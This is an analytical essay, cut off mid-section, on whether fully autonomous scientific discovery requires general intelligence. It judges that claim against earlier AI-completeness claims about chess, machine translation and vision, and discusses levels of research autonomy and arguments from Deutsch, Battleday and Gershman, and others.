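# Does Autonomous Scientific Discovery Require General Intelligence? The Claim Judged Against Earlier AI-Completeness Claims

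## What the claim says and what counts as an autonomous discovery

In autonomous scientific discovery, a machine finds new scientific knowledge by carrying out the research itself, with little or no human help. Computers have long done parts of this work. In the 1960s and 1970s, Stanford University's DENDRAL program inferred molecular structures from chemical measurements, and today's AI systems predict protein shapes, propose drug candidates and prove theorems. Many people nevertheless hold that a machine would need general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform the whole range of intellectual tasks that people can do, including unfamiliar ones, to make Nobel-level discoveries on its own. Researchers made similar claims in earlier decades about chess, translation and vision.

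The claim has practical consequences. A specialised system is one that engineers build and train for a single kind of problem, as Google DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict protein structure. If such systems can make major discoveries, society could have much of the benefit of AI in science without building general AI or taking on whatever risks it brings. If they cannot, anyone who wants the discoveries has a reason to want general AI as well. However, people already make discoveries with specialised systems, so some of the benefit is available either way. The claim concerns only machines that work alone, and it leaves open how much of the benefit depends on their doing so.

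### "AI-complete" and its model

The shorthand for a claim of this kind is "AI-complete". By the usual account, the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term in the 1980s, modeled on "NP-complete" from complexity theory. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with their size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, even if nobody knows a quick way to find one. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a quick mechanical procedure, called a reduction, can turn every other problem in the class into it, so a fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them. Computer scientists prove that problems are NP-complete case by case, as Richard Karp did for 21 problems in a 1972 paper.

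"AI-complete" came into use without any such proofs. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution "presupposes a solution to the 'strong AI problem'", meaning the building of a human-level intelligence, and describes such a problem as "just too hard". Its examples are vision and natural language. Both may look self-contained, but according to the entry, all attempts so far have failed because of the amount of context and intelligence the problems seem to require. This argument rests on past failures, and later attempts could succeed. The sentence about failed attempts is the same in the 1991 and 2003 editions, except for the year in brackets after "so far".

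Some researchers have tried to supply the missing theory. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, proposed a model of computation that includes a human. In 2012 Roman Yampolskiy went further in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, offering definitions and reductions based on a "Human Oracle", an imaginary function that can compute whatever any human mind can. He defines a problem as AI-complete if the Oracle can solve it and a quick procedure can convert every other Oracle-solvable problem into it. His first example is the Turing Test, in which a judge questions an unseen respondent and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The judge can pose any problem that people can solve as a question, with the solution as the expected answer, so all such problems reduce to the test. He then argues that a machine able to answer any question could pass the Turing Test, and that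 one able to understand any speech could answer any question, since software can read the question aloud. Chess does not meet the definition, because a board position can encode only a limited amount of information.

These reductions prove less than they seem to. The Oracle pools all human minds, whereas a respondent in a Turing Test only has to pass for one person, who may be unable to answer a question about quantum chemistry. The argument needs a test that demands the best answer anyone could give. The later steps link problems that are general by definition, such as "answer any question." Yampolskiy's paper lists vision and machine translation only as unproven candidates, and scientific discovery is not among them.

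His scheme suggests that discovery would be AI-hard rather than AI-complete. He classes programming as AI-hard, meaning at least as hard as an AI-complete problem, but not as AI-complete, because many programming tasks are beyond the Human Oracle too. So are discoveries that nobody has yet made. But to establish that discovery is even AI-hard, someone would have to show how to turn any question in a conversation into a research problem whose solution is the reply. No such procedure is apparent for AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes from amino-acid sequences. The procedure is easy for a machine that accepts any scientific question in plain language, but the argument then assumes the machine's breadth from the start.

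The *AI-Complete* page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, defines an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is equivalent to creating artificial general intelligence, but notes that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem is. Equivalence is certainly too strong a claim for Nobel-level discovery. Nearly everyone has general intelligence and almost nobody wins a Nobel Prize, so a generally intelligent machine might never make such a discovery either. The serious claim is that general intelligence is required, though other things may be required too.

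### Three claims under one name

Even this narrower assertion has three versions that require different evidence. The necessity claim is that only a generally intelligent system could make a Nobel-level discovery on its own. A single system that did so, at any date, while unable to learn unfamiliar tasks outside its field would refute it. The prediction is that the first system to make such a discovery will be generally intelligent, so only that first system could refute it. The test claim is that making such a discovery shows a system to be generally intelligent. A system that earned full credit for a discovery but then failed independent checks of its generality would refute it.

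The prediction could come true even if general intelligence is not necessary. If the best-funded laboratories build general systems, a general system may well make the first autonomous discovery, even though a specialised one could have done it a few years later at a fraction of the cost. If a specialised system later succeeded, the prediction would still be correct, but the necessity claim would be false. The test claim, unlike the necessity claim, assumes that the machine really did the work. Suppose that only general intelligence can make such discoveries alone, and that a team credits its machine with one when a chemist on the team had picked the question and thrown out the nonsensical results. Observers who applied the test would wrongly conclude that the machine was generally intelligent, but the necessity claim would still be true.

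The versions are easy to confuse. Yampolskiy quotes a passage on vision from Stuart Shapiro's *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* (1992) in which general intelligence "may be needed" to interpret images and, in the same sentence, correct interpretation "implies general intelligence". The sentence goes from a possible requirement to a test for general intelligence without an argument.

### Broad is not the same as general

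John Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, described the "expert systems" of his day, programs that applied between 300 and 15,000 hand-written rules to one narrow domain and failed abruptly outside it. He also wrote that fairly simple programs could reproduce the knowledge of experts, while common sense remained practically out of reach. If he was right, a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to how much general intelligence a machine needs to do it.

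A general-purpose model is a model, usually a language model, that developers train on broad data and that people can use for many tasks. It may write code, summarise papers in forty fields and suggest experiments without being generally intelligent, because general intelligence also includes learning tasks that its training did not prepare it for. A model may be able to do many tasks simply because its training data were broad. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Ding and Li in which language models in simulated discovery settings could extend known results step by step but consistently missed the anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. Newer models may do better, but the experiment shows that a model can have wide knowledge without recognising when to abandon a hypothesis.

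Discovery might require a system broader than AlphaFold but short of general intelligence. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), a paper on AI agents that run studies with human participants, argues for more general-purpose systems on the ground that the literature has grown too large and specialised for researchers to combine. Reading across disciplines requires breadth, but it may not require everything a person can do. A great discovery by a broad model that lacked general intelligence would refute the necessity claim just as surely as one by a narrow model.

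People will continue to dispute where general intelligence begins. Mallery noted in 1988 that AI research had no generally accepted definition of intelligence and that many leading figures declined to offer one. Clear cases, such as a protein predictor that can do nothing else, will therefore be stronger evidence than a language model near the boundary of general intelligence.

### The steps of a discovery

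"Making a discovery" covers several kinds of work, and a machine may do only some of them. Bisht and colleagues' running example is the search for a solid material that could replace the liquid electrolyte in lithium batteries.

Someone first has to choose the problem. A better electrolyte might conduct ions faster, stay stable where it touches the electrodes, or be easier to manufacture. MatterGen, a model that generates candidate inorganic materials, can target whichever property its users specify, but the users have to decide which property is holding the field back. Bisht and colleagues regard choosing a problem as different in kind from solving one, because it requires weighing theoretical significance, feasibility, need and resources in ways that are hard to specify formally. Whether the difference is one of kind is debatable, but it is much harder to deny that people currently make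 the choice.

The problem then needs a representation, meaning the variables, categories and language used to state it. Ross King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, writes that a scientist "can discover only what its language enables it to represent". A search that describes electrolytes only by crystal structure and predicted conductivity will never propose a change in how the factory processes the powder. The representation also fixes the hypothesis space, the set of candidate answers that a method can state and consider. Forming a hypothesis means picking an answer worth testing from that space, and sometimes finding that the space has to be larger.

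Tests vary widely in how long they take. In mathematics, software can check a formal proof, or return a detailed error, within seconds. For the battery material, a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and yields only a proxy for stability, and an attempt to make the substance can take months. The result then needs interpreting. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which no periodic crystal could produce under the accepted theory of crystals. He could have dismissed it as an error, but he defended the observation through years of hostility, and the material turned out to be a new kind of ordered solid, the quasicrystal.

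The last element is the judgement of importance, which determines whether a discovery counts as "Nobel-level". Shechtman received his prize 29 years after the observation. People debating AI cannot wait that long, so in practice they will judge a machine's discovery by specialists' early estimates of its importance, which may be too high or too low.

Later steps can lead back to earlier ones, as a strange result may force a new representation or a different question. The best-known AI results mostly involve the middle steps. Bisht and colleagues list a drug candidate for an eye disease, millions of proposed crystal structures, and reports that span several sciences. They point out that in every case people specified the problem, provided the data and set the criteria for success. King similarly says that prediction by models such as AlphaFold, whose database covers more than 200 million proteins,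 is valuable but that prediction alone is not scientific autonomy.

### Degrees of autonomy

Bisht and colleagues reserve "end-to-end autonomous discovery" for a full cycle, from selecting the problem to communicating the result, without meaningful human involvement. They call a system a "co-scientist" if people keep at least one of four jobs: specifying the problem, operating the instruments, physically carrying out the experiments, or interpreting the results. This standard is clear but slightly odd. A machine that chose the question, conceived the theory and designed the decisive experiment would still be only a co-scientist if a technician carried out the experiment, yet theoretical physicists get credit for discoveries when other people do the lab work.

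King's scale is finer, with six levels based on how much people intervene. He has a stake in the subject because he helped build Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast genes. He presents Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge by itself.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Runs only the calculations, searches or transformations that people explicitly request | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
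| 1: Task autonomy | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving literature | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: Workflow autonomy | Combines several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a question and a space of experiments fixed in advance | Set the objective, the available actions and the limits |
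| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Formulates subsidiary questions, generates hypotheses, runs experiments and communicates conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, runs extended programmes | Take no part in the discovery process |

King insists that researchers should report autonomy separately from other qualities, such as capability, generality (the range of domains in which a system works), reliability and scientific significance. He notes that an important discovery could come from a system at Level 3, and that one at Level 5 could turn out work that is trivial or wrong. A very capable system may also run under close supervision for safety or legal reasons, so a low autonomy level does not prove low ability.

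The necessity claim links three of the qualities that King separates by holding that high significance and high autonomy together require high generality. Adam had a closed loop but very little generality, since it worked in one narrow, highly structured area of biology. It shows that Level 3 autonomy does not require general intelligence, but it does not refute the necessity claim, because nobody thinks its findings were of Nobel rank.

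How strong the claim is therefore depends on which level its defender has in mind. At Level 3 the claim is bold, because a specialised laboratory robot that found a great drug while working on a question set by its owners would refute it. At Level 5 it is much safer but less interesting, because a machine that picks out important problems and invents the concepts to solve them already has much of what people mean by general intelligence, though King's scheme allows that it might do so in only one science. Level 4 is the fairest comparison with human researchers. A biologist at a cancer institute works in a field and on a budget that other people chose, with periodic reviews, yet a cure she finds still counts as her discovery.

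## Earlier claims of the same kind about chess, translation and vision

Machines have become good at chess, translation and vision since researchers first linked those tasks to general intelligence. The old arguments were wrong in different ways, but parts of them are still sound.

### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon published a paper on the chess program they had written. They wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their reason was that chess has far too many possible games for any machine to play through. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated the number in 1950 at around 10^120. People cope by considering only a few well-chosen moves. It seemed that a program that played like a master would need the same skill at selection, and that its creators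 would have learned something deep about thinking. This is a test claim, since it treats success at chess as evidence of something much broader. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

In his popular book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a chess program would need general intelligence to be able to beat anyone. Such programs would be "programs of general intelligence", as temperamental as people, and one of them might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, connects this speculation to the theme of the whole book, that a reasoner must be able to step outside the level at which it is working and look at that level from above.

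In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3.5 to 2.5 over six games, mainly by search. A chess program builds a tree of its own possible moves, the opponent's replies, its replies to those, and so on. It scores the position at the end of each branch, then works backwards, assuming that both sides choose what is best for them. Alpha-beta pruning saves much of this work. If White already has a move that keeps the game level, and Black's first reply to a second move wins White's queen, the program can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies.

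*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes how the machine divided this work. One processor searched the top of the tree, 29 others searched the next few levels, and 480 purpose-built chips searched the last few. The system examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. A three-minute search covered every line to a depth of about 12 plies (a ply is one move by one player), except those it could safely prune, and followed some forcing sequences much further. It scored positions on about 8,000 features, most of which the team had chosen and weighted by hand. One table rated rooks by the pawns and pieces in front of them, and gave partial credit to a rook behind a pawn that could capture and so open the file. The team considered that detail critical in the second game. Grandmasters supplied an opening book of about 4,000 positions, and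 the program also took guidance from a database of 700,000 games.

Hofstadter's prediction was wrong as a claim about playing chess. Davis thought so even before the 1997 match, when Kasparov had just beaten an earlier Deep Blue 4 to 2. But he pointed out that the program could not have explained what checkmate was, or said whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one, and he thought Hofstadter was right about something deeper. Kasparov had won in 1996 by finding and exploiting the machine's weaknesses, and Davis expected reasoners who can abstract in this way to keep a great advantage in creativity and adaptation, whatever happened in the next match.

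People did the adapting for the machine, so the rematch did not refute him. Campbell and colleagues had found the search good enough and spent most of the time between the matches on how the machine scored positions. They added many new features to address faults they had noticed in the 1996 games and in practice games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. So a machine without general intelligence could beat the champion, but with generally intelligent people diagnosing its mistakes.

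AlphaZero, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, removed most of that help. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of chess and no human games, openings or scoring features. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, p, and a forecast of the result, v. Before each move, the program explores possible continuations, favouring moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions and that it has tried less often. How often it tries each move gives a revised set of probabilities, π. When the game ends with the result z (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

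l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises errors in predicting the result. The second penalises the gap between the network's initial probabilities and those the search produced, and the third, scaled by a constant c, keeps the weights small. The search plays better than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, and the next search starts from a better network.

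After four hours of training, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the leading conventional program. In a match of 100 games it won 28 and drew 72. Some chess programmers objected that the match settings had handicapped Stockfish, but Scientific American reported that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six in a later match of 1,000. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, which bears out one part of what Newell, Shaw and Simon believed, that good selection can make up for a great deal of calculation. But AlphaZero learned to be selective by playing only chess against itself, millions of times, and it gained no broader abilities from this training.

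"General" in the title of the AlphaZero paper refers to the learning method. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of three games: chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. The same method can therefore produce a champion in each of several fields, even though no champion can work outside its own.

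### Translation

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University who had worked on machine translation since the early 1950s, gave a much more careful argument against the feasibility of fully automatic translation comparable in quality to a qualified human translator's. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a short appendix, uses the example of a child's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. The story then says, "The box was in the pen."

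Bar-Hillel's example was a short story in which a boy looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." Even if "pen" could mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, he claimed, no existing or imaginable program would let a computer pick the enclosure, as every competent reader does at once. The usual reply was that the machine should look at more of the surrounding text. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped to start machine translation, had proposed that an ambiguous word's meaning would become clear if one could see enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel accepted this only for intelligent readers, because they know roughly how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens are. The story does not contain that information, and a longer extract might not either.

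His colleagues asked why they should not give the machine this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts, since someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them. A machine might do so too, but Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for how. He concluded that high-quality machine translation would always need a human editor to correct the output, and that the field should work on building partnerships between machine and editor.

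Another example in the appendix concerned programs that choose a word's meaning from the words nearby. The pen is for writing in "The pen was in the inkstand" but not in "The inkstand was in the pen". A method that uses only which words appear together would treat the two sentences alike.

Bar-Hillel allowed that such sentences might be absent from whole scientific articles, but argued that a translator of professional quality has to cope with them whenever they occur. He also warned against extrapolating from early progress. A program might reduce tens of thousands of possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence to about eighty, and its developers might think the job nearly done, but the remainder would take many times the effort already spent, and a few percent would stay out of reach forever. Bar-Hillel (1962) went further, writing that fully autonomous translation would "never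 approach" the quality of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts.

None of this is a claim that translation requires general intelligence, though others made that claim later. Stuart Shapiro's encyclopedia of AI, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, says that understanding natural language takes encyclopedic knowledge and "therefore" that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. The inference is weak because broad knowledge is not general intelligence.

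The first systems to translate usefully across many subjects relied on the statistics of existing translations. From the late 1980s, researchers at IBM worked from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e that made P(e) × P(f | e) as large as possible. P(e) is how likely e is as a piece of English, and P(f | e) is how likely f is as a translation of e. The program estimated both by counting. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), the survey whose appendix contains the pen argument, had criticised "the overestimation of statistics" in one section. Bar-Hillel was wrong about this in the long run, but his objection did apply to the early statistical systems. They generally translated one sentence at a time and weighed only a few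 neighbouring words, so they could not have used the earlier sentence about little John looking for his toy box to interpret "pen".

Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016. A neural translator represents each word by a list of numbers that depends on the other words in the sentence, so "pen" gets a different representation beside "inkstand" than beside "toddler". The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in 2017 as a translation system. These specialised systems were trained on pairs of sentences and could do little besides translate. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported that their system had matched human translators on Chinese news. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk then asked professional translators to judge the same material as whole documents. The judges clearly preferred the human versions, but this preference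 was much weaker when they saw sentences in isolation.

Hofstadter tested Google Translate in an essay for *The Atlantic* in the same year. He gave it a passage about a couple who have his car and her car, his towels and her towels. French possessives agree with the thing owned, not the owner, so the output read "sa voiture et sa voiture" and lost the distinction between his and hers. A human translator would have noticed this and found another way to express it.

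General-purpose language models do far better with sentences of this kind. By learning to predict the next word across a vast range of text, they also learn a great deal about which things fit inside others. Given the story of little John, current models translate "pen" as a playpen, and when prompted for a reason, their explanations refer to the size of the box. That success proves little by itself, since the example is famous and appears in many of the papers on which such models train. A better test is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of puzzles that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In one, a trophy does not fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the system has to identify what "it" refers to. By 2019 a language model with extra training on similar puzzles got about 90% of the set right. The model was modest by later standards, and nobody considered it generally intelligent.

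Bar-Hillel was therefore right that translation needs broad knowledge of the world and that more context cannot replace it. He was also right about the foreseeable future, if that means the next several decades. But he wrongly assumed that someone would have to write the encyclopedia and devise the rules for drawing inferences from it. Training on text gave machines a rough version of both. The systems that handle his kind of sentence best are very broad, which fits his argument, but needing breadth does not show that translation needs general intelligence.

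Machine translation still falls short of Bar-Hillel's standard. Quality drops for languages with little written material online, and models can lose wordplay, tone or consistency over a long text. The 2024 report on the main annual comparison of translation systems has the subtitle "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" (LLM stands for large language model, and MT for machine translation). Human post-editing of machine output is now an ordinary commercial service with its own international standard. Bar-Hillel also foresaw one of the editor's difficulties. He noted that specialised glossaries are usually right, but that the rare wrong word still produces a meaningful sentence, so the editor sees no sign of the error. Fluent neural translations hide errors in the same way.

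### Vision

Nobody produced an argument about vision as exact as Bar-Hillel's. The Jargon File bases its case on past failures and the need for context, and it defines "The Vision Problem" as building a system that can see as well as a human. The claim that vision is AI-complete is stronger if seeing includes working out why everyone in a photograph is looking at the door than if it only includes naming the main object.

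Machines mastered the first of these between 2012 and 2015. They were tested in an annual competition that used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, and the programs then had to label new ones. A program could offer five labels for each picture, and the organisers counted an error if none of the five was correct.

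| Year | Winning entry | Error rate with five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | A system with hand-designed image features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers | 15.3% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet, 22 layers | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet, 152 layers | 3.6% |

The next-best program after AlexNet in 2012 had an error rate of 26.2%, so nearly all of that year's progress came from one change of method. Earlier programs looked for edges, textures and other features that engineers had specified. AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, passes the results to another layer of filters, and learns from labelled examples what the filters should detect. It had about 60 million adjustable weights and was trained in under a week on two gaming graphics cards.

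Newspapers reported in 2015 that computers had surpassed people, but the human error rate behind that claim came from one person. The competition's organisers reported in a 2015 paper that one of them, Andrej Karpathy, had practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others with an error rate of 5.1%. A second person, who labelled 258 images, got 12% wrong. Much of the difficulty for people came from the categories, which included more than a hundred breeds of dog. ResNet thus beat one practised person at a task that partly tests knowledge of dog breeds. The result was still remarkable, and it came from a program that could only label pictures. The claim that vision needs general intelligence therefore failed for object recognition.

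The Jargon File's point about context has held up better. Networks of this kind learned to use context, but only as associations. In 2018 Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona showed that a recogniser could identify cows in a pasture but miss them on a beach, because it had learned to associate cows with grass. Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw a cat, while the standard networks mostly answered "elephant".

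Present-day general-purpose models take in images along with text and can describe a scene, read a chart or explain a joke in a cartoon, which is much nearer to what the Jargon File meant by seeing. But in 2024 Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues gave four leading models seven tasks that people find trivial, such as counting how often two lines cross or saying whether two circles overlap, and the models averaged under 60% accuracy. Newer models may well have closed much of that gap. These failures do not show that seeing as well as a person takes general intelligence, since a better image-processing component might fix them. But no specialised system has yet matched people across everything that seeing involves, so the claim is still untested for the Vision Problem as the Jargon File defined it.

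## The case that discovery needs general intelligence

The better arguments about discovery start from what a discoverer has to do, whereas the Jargon File's argument relied on past failures. The people who make these arguments have different aims, and some of their claims are much weaker than saying that general intelligence is necessary.

### Explanation

The physicist David Deutsch gives the most direct argument that discovery needs general intelligence. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that scientists guess at theories rather than derive them from observations, then use observation and criticism to weed out the bad guesses. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch adds that Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities as evidence comes in, cannot supply the guesses because it only adjusts or chooses among existing ideas. New explanations therefore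 require creativity, which he sees as a mixture of conjecture and criticism. Deutsch thinks there is fundamentally only one way to create explanatory knowledge, so he classes anything that can do it, human or artificial, as a person. He also holds that people are "universal explainers", able in principle to understand whatever can be explained.

He contrasts this with chess programs. Since Alan Turing designed one in 1948, he says, every improvement has come from restricting the program more tightly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. A person trying to understand something has no such fixed goal, because objectives are ideas too, and they change during the search. For a general intelligence "the whole space of ideas must be open", whereas a specialised system does well because its designers have closed off most of that space.

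Deutsch regards prediction as a small part of thinking. The forum thread *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* quotes an essay in which he recalls seeing thousands of dates that began with 19, until one day they began with 20. He was not surprised, because he knew how calendars work, but someone who only extrapolated would have been. He also imagines asking a programmer for software that produces new explanations of dark matter. If the programmer lists the acceptable answers, none of them will be new.

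One commenter in the thread replies that the programmer doesn't need such a list, only a way to check each candidate against the data. Another points out that there are far too many candidates to check, so the program would have to recognise which half-formed explanations were getting closer. That is a serious difficulty, but it concerns efficiency and does not show that only a universal explainer could overcome it.

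Deutsch's own argument does not establish that a creative mind must be universal. Even if explaining something new does take free conjecture and criticism, a machine might conjecture and criticise freely in immunology and be helpless at everything else, as King's scheme allows. The universality of people is also open to doubt. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel told Deutsch that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and asked whether they could create the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch's 2019 essay offers a possible answer. It argues that prehistoric people had the full capacity for thought but invented almost nothing for hundreds of thousands of years because their cultures suppressed novelty. If the theory is defended this way, nobody's failure to explain something can count as evidence against it.

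Many discoveries are not explanations. The physicist Iulia Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, separates discovering a phenomenon from understanding it. In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta, Stanislaw Ulam and Mary Tsingou used an early computer at Los Alamos to simulate a chain of masses joined by slightly irregular springs. They expected the energy to end up evenly spread, but it spread out and then came back. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes having a computer search possible axioms for logic in order. It found a single axiom with six operations, when the shortest known had nine, and he says he could never have constructed it himself. Deutsch could fairly answer that in both cases people chose what to run and saw why the result mattered. But the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went partly to the makers of AlphaFold, which does not explain how proteins fold, so a Nobel-level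 result does not have to be a new explanation.

If the step to universality held, all three versions of the claim would follow for explanatory discoveries, because any machine that made such a discovery would be generally intelligent. Without that step, the argument shows only that the machine must be creative in its own field.

### Relevance

Deutsch has a second argument that might close the gap. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a podcast transcript, he says that nobody can tell in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will need. Someone in 1900 who was asked how the world could generate all the electricity it wanted by 2000 would never have mentioned the uranium atom, even though physicists had just discovered radioactivity. A machine built in 1900 that could not think about uranium would never have invented nuclear power. Deutsch thinks that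 aiming only for small improvements runs into the same problem, because any series of them eventually reaches a dead end unless it can leave the domain its designers set.

This shows that for any specialised system there are discoveries it cannot make. It does not show that no specialised system can make even one great discovery alone. The 1900 machine would have missed nuclear power, but it might have made another major discovery. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk and his colleagues at Bayer tested one dye after another on infected mice until they found one that cured streptococcal infections, and the work won him a Nobel Prize. The answer was inside the domain they were searching, although people had to choose that domain.

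Steven Pinker, the psychologist on the other side of the dialogue, accepts that a discoverer may need unlimited knowledge but asks why it would need unlimited goals. People could assign a machine to find a new cure, and it would need no other goal. Deutsch answers that a creative system always faces conflicting goals. In 1900, he argues, it would have had to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy, and to choose well it would have needed values that it could revise. Pinker's argument is stronger, since a machine can revise its means without giving up its end.

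The relevance argument resembles Bar-Hillel's argument about the box in the pen, a problem that training on text has largely solved. But his example depended on the rough size of a playpen, which everyone knew in 1960. The relevant facts about uranium were still unknown in 1900, and chemists did not find evidence of fission until 1938. A model trained on everything written by 1900 would still have had to discover those facts, in a field that seemed to have nothing to do with power stations.

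Relevance therefore gives some support to the prediction, because a broad system has more routes to a discovery and so is more likely to make it first. Relevance supports the claim that discovery requires general intelligence only if the goal is one machine that can solve every problem in science.

### Finding the problem

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, place the difficulty at an earlier stage. In what they call the "easy problem", scientists specify an input, an output and a way to score answers, and an algorithm then searches for the best one. The "hard problem" is to come up with the problem, which means deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints existing knowledge puts on it. Once scientists have settled both, only the easy problem remains, though they often have to go back because a paradox or a new observation shows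 that they were solving the wrong one. Battleday and Gershman describe great scientists as "ordinary optimizers of extraordinary optimization problems", and add that graduate students do a modest version of this whenever they work out what to study.

Their clearest example is a program from the 1980s, STAHLp, that rediscovered oxygen. Its creators gave it two beliefs from eighteenth-century chemistry. In the first, calx is the powder that forms when mercury is heated in air, and phlogiston is the fiery substance that chemists thought metals gave off:

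mercury = calx + phlogiston

calx = mercury + a colourless gas

Substituting the first line's components of mercury into the second line gives calx = calx + phlogiston + gas, which means the powder contains itself and two other things. The program detects this contradiction, searches for the repair that changes its other beliefs least, and adds the gas to the mercury side of the first line.

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier could not have started there. Most chemists on the European continent did not think that air could enter into chemical combinations, so they did not routinely measure it, and the term "oxygen" could not have appeared in the first line. He had to redefine chemistry to include gases, get equipment to measure their densities, and test theories by whether the weight was the same before and after a reaction. The program's creators had also removed conflicting evidence.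 Lavoisier faced a good deal of inconclusive, or even negative, evidence on whether metals other than lead gained weight on heating.

AlphaFold's designers also did some of this harder work. The original protein-folding problem was to explain the physical process by which a chain of N amino acids settles into one of roughly 8^N possible shapes. The DeepMind team chose to predict only the final shape. This let them use huge databases of related sequences, which contain much information about finished structures but little about how they form. Battleday and Gershman consider this change of problem, made by people rather than by AlphaFold, part of the genius of the work.

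These cases show that people have framed the problems so far, but not that only a general intelligence could. Battleday and Gershman do not make that stronger claim. They want researchers to study how scientists frame problems and then build machines that do the same. They call the AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024, "arguably the first artificial scientist that addresses the hard problem". It uses language models to propose changes to a small machine-learning program, check online whether the ideas are new, run the experiments and write a paper. Most of its ideas were modest, such as adding a component that had worked elsewhere, and people supplied the starting code and the goal of reducing the program's error.

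A better argument that the hard problem requires general intelligence rests on taste. Battleday and Gershman say that social, aesthetic and practical considerations decide which problems are worth posing, and that students absorb them from advisers, lab meetings and conferences. A machine with good taste might therefore need to understand a great deal about people. Broad knowledge also helps with framing a problem. When James Clerk Maxwell was developing his theory of electromagnetism, he modelled magnetism as whirling vortices, saw that neighbouring vortices would rub against each other, and remembered the idle wheels that engineers put between gears. The wheels became his model of electric current, an analogy that a machine that knew only about magnets could not have drawn.

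But a system could have wide knowledge of physics and engineering, and good taste in one field, without being able to learn everything a person can. People also still set the high-level goals at King's Level 4. The hard problem gives some support to the claim that discovery needs general intelligence if the machine must choose its own questions from all of science, but very little if it works within a research programme. The Einstein test, in which a machine confined to the physics of an earlier period tries to reach a later breakthrough, is meant to measure the same ability to reframe a problem.

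### The whole job

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei asks what it would take to speed up an entire science. Amodei was once a biologist and now runs Anthropic, which sells general-purpose models. He says many biologists think AI can analyse their data better but cannot produce more data or improve its quality. He replies that they should picture "a virtual biologist who performs all the tasks biologists do", including designing experiments, running them through lab robots or human assistants, and inventing new methods of measurement.

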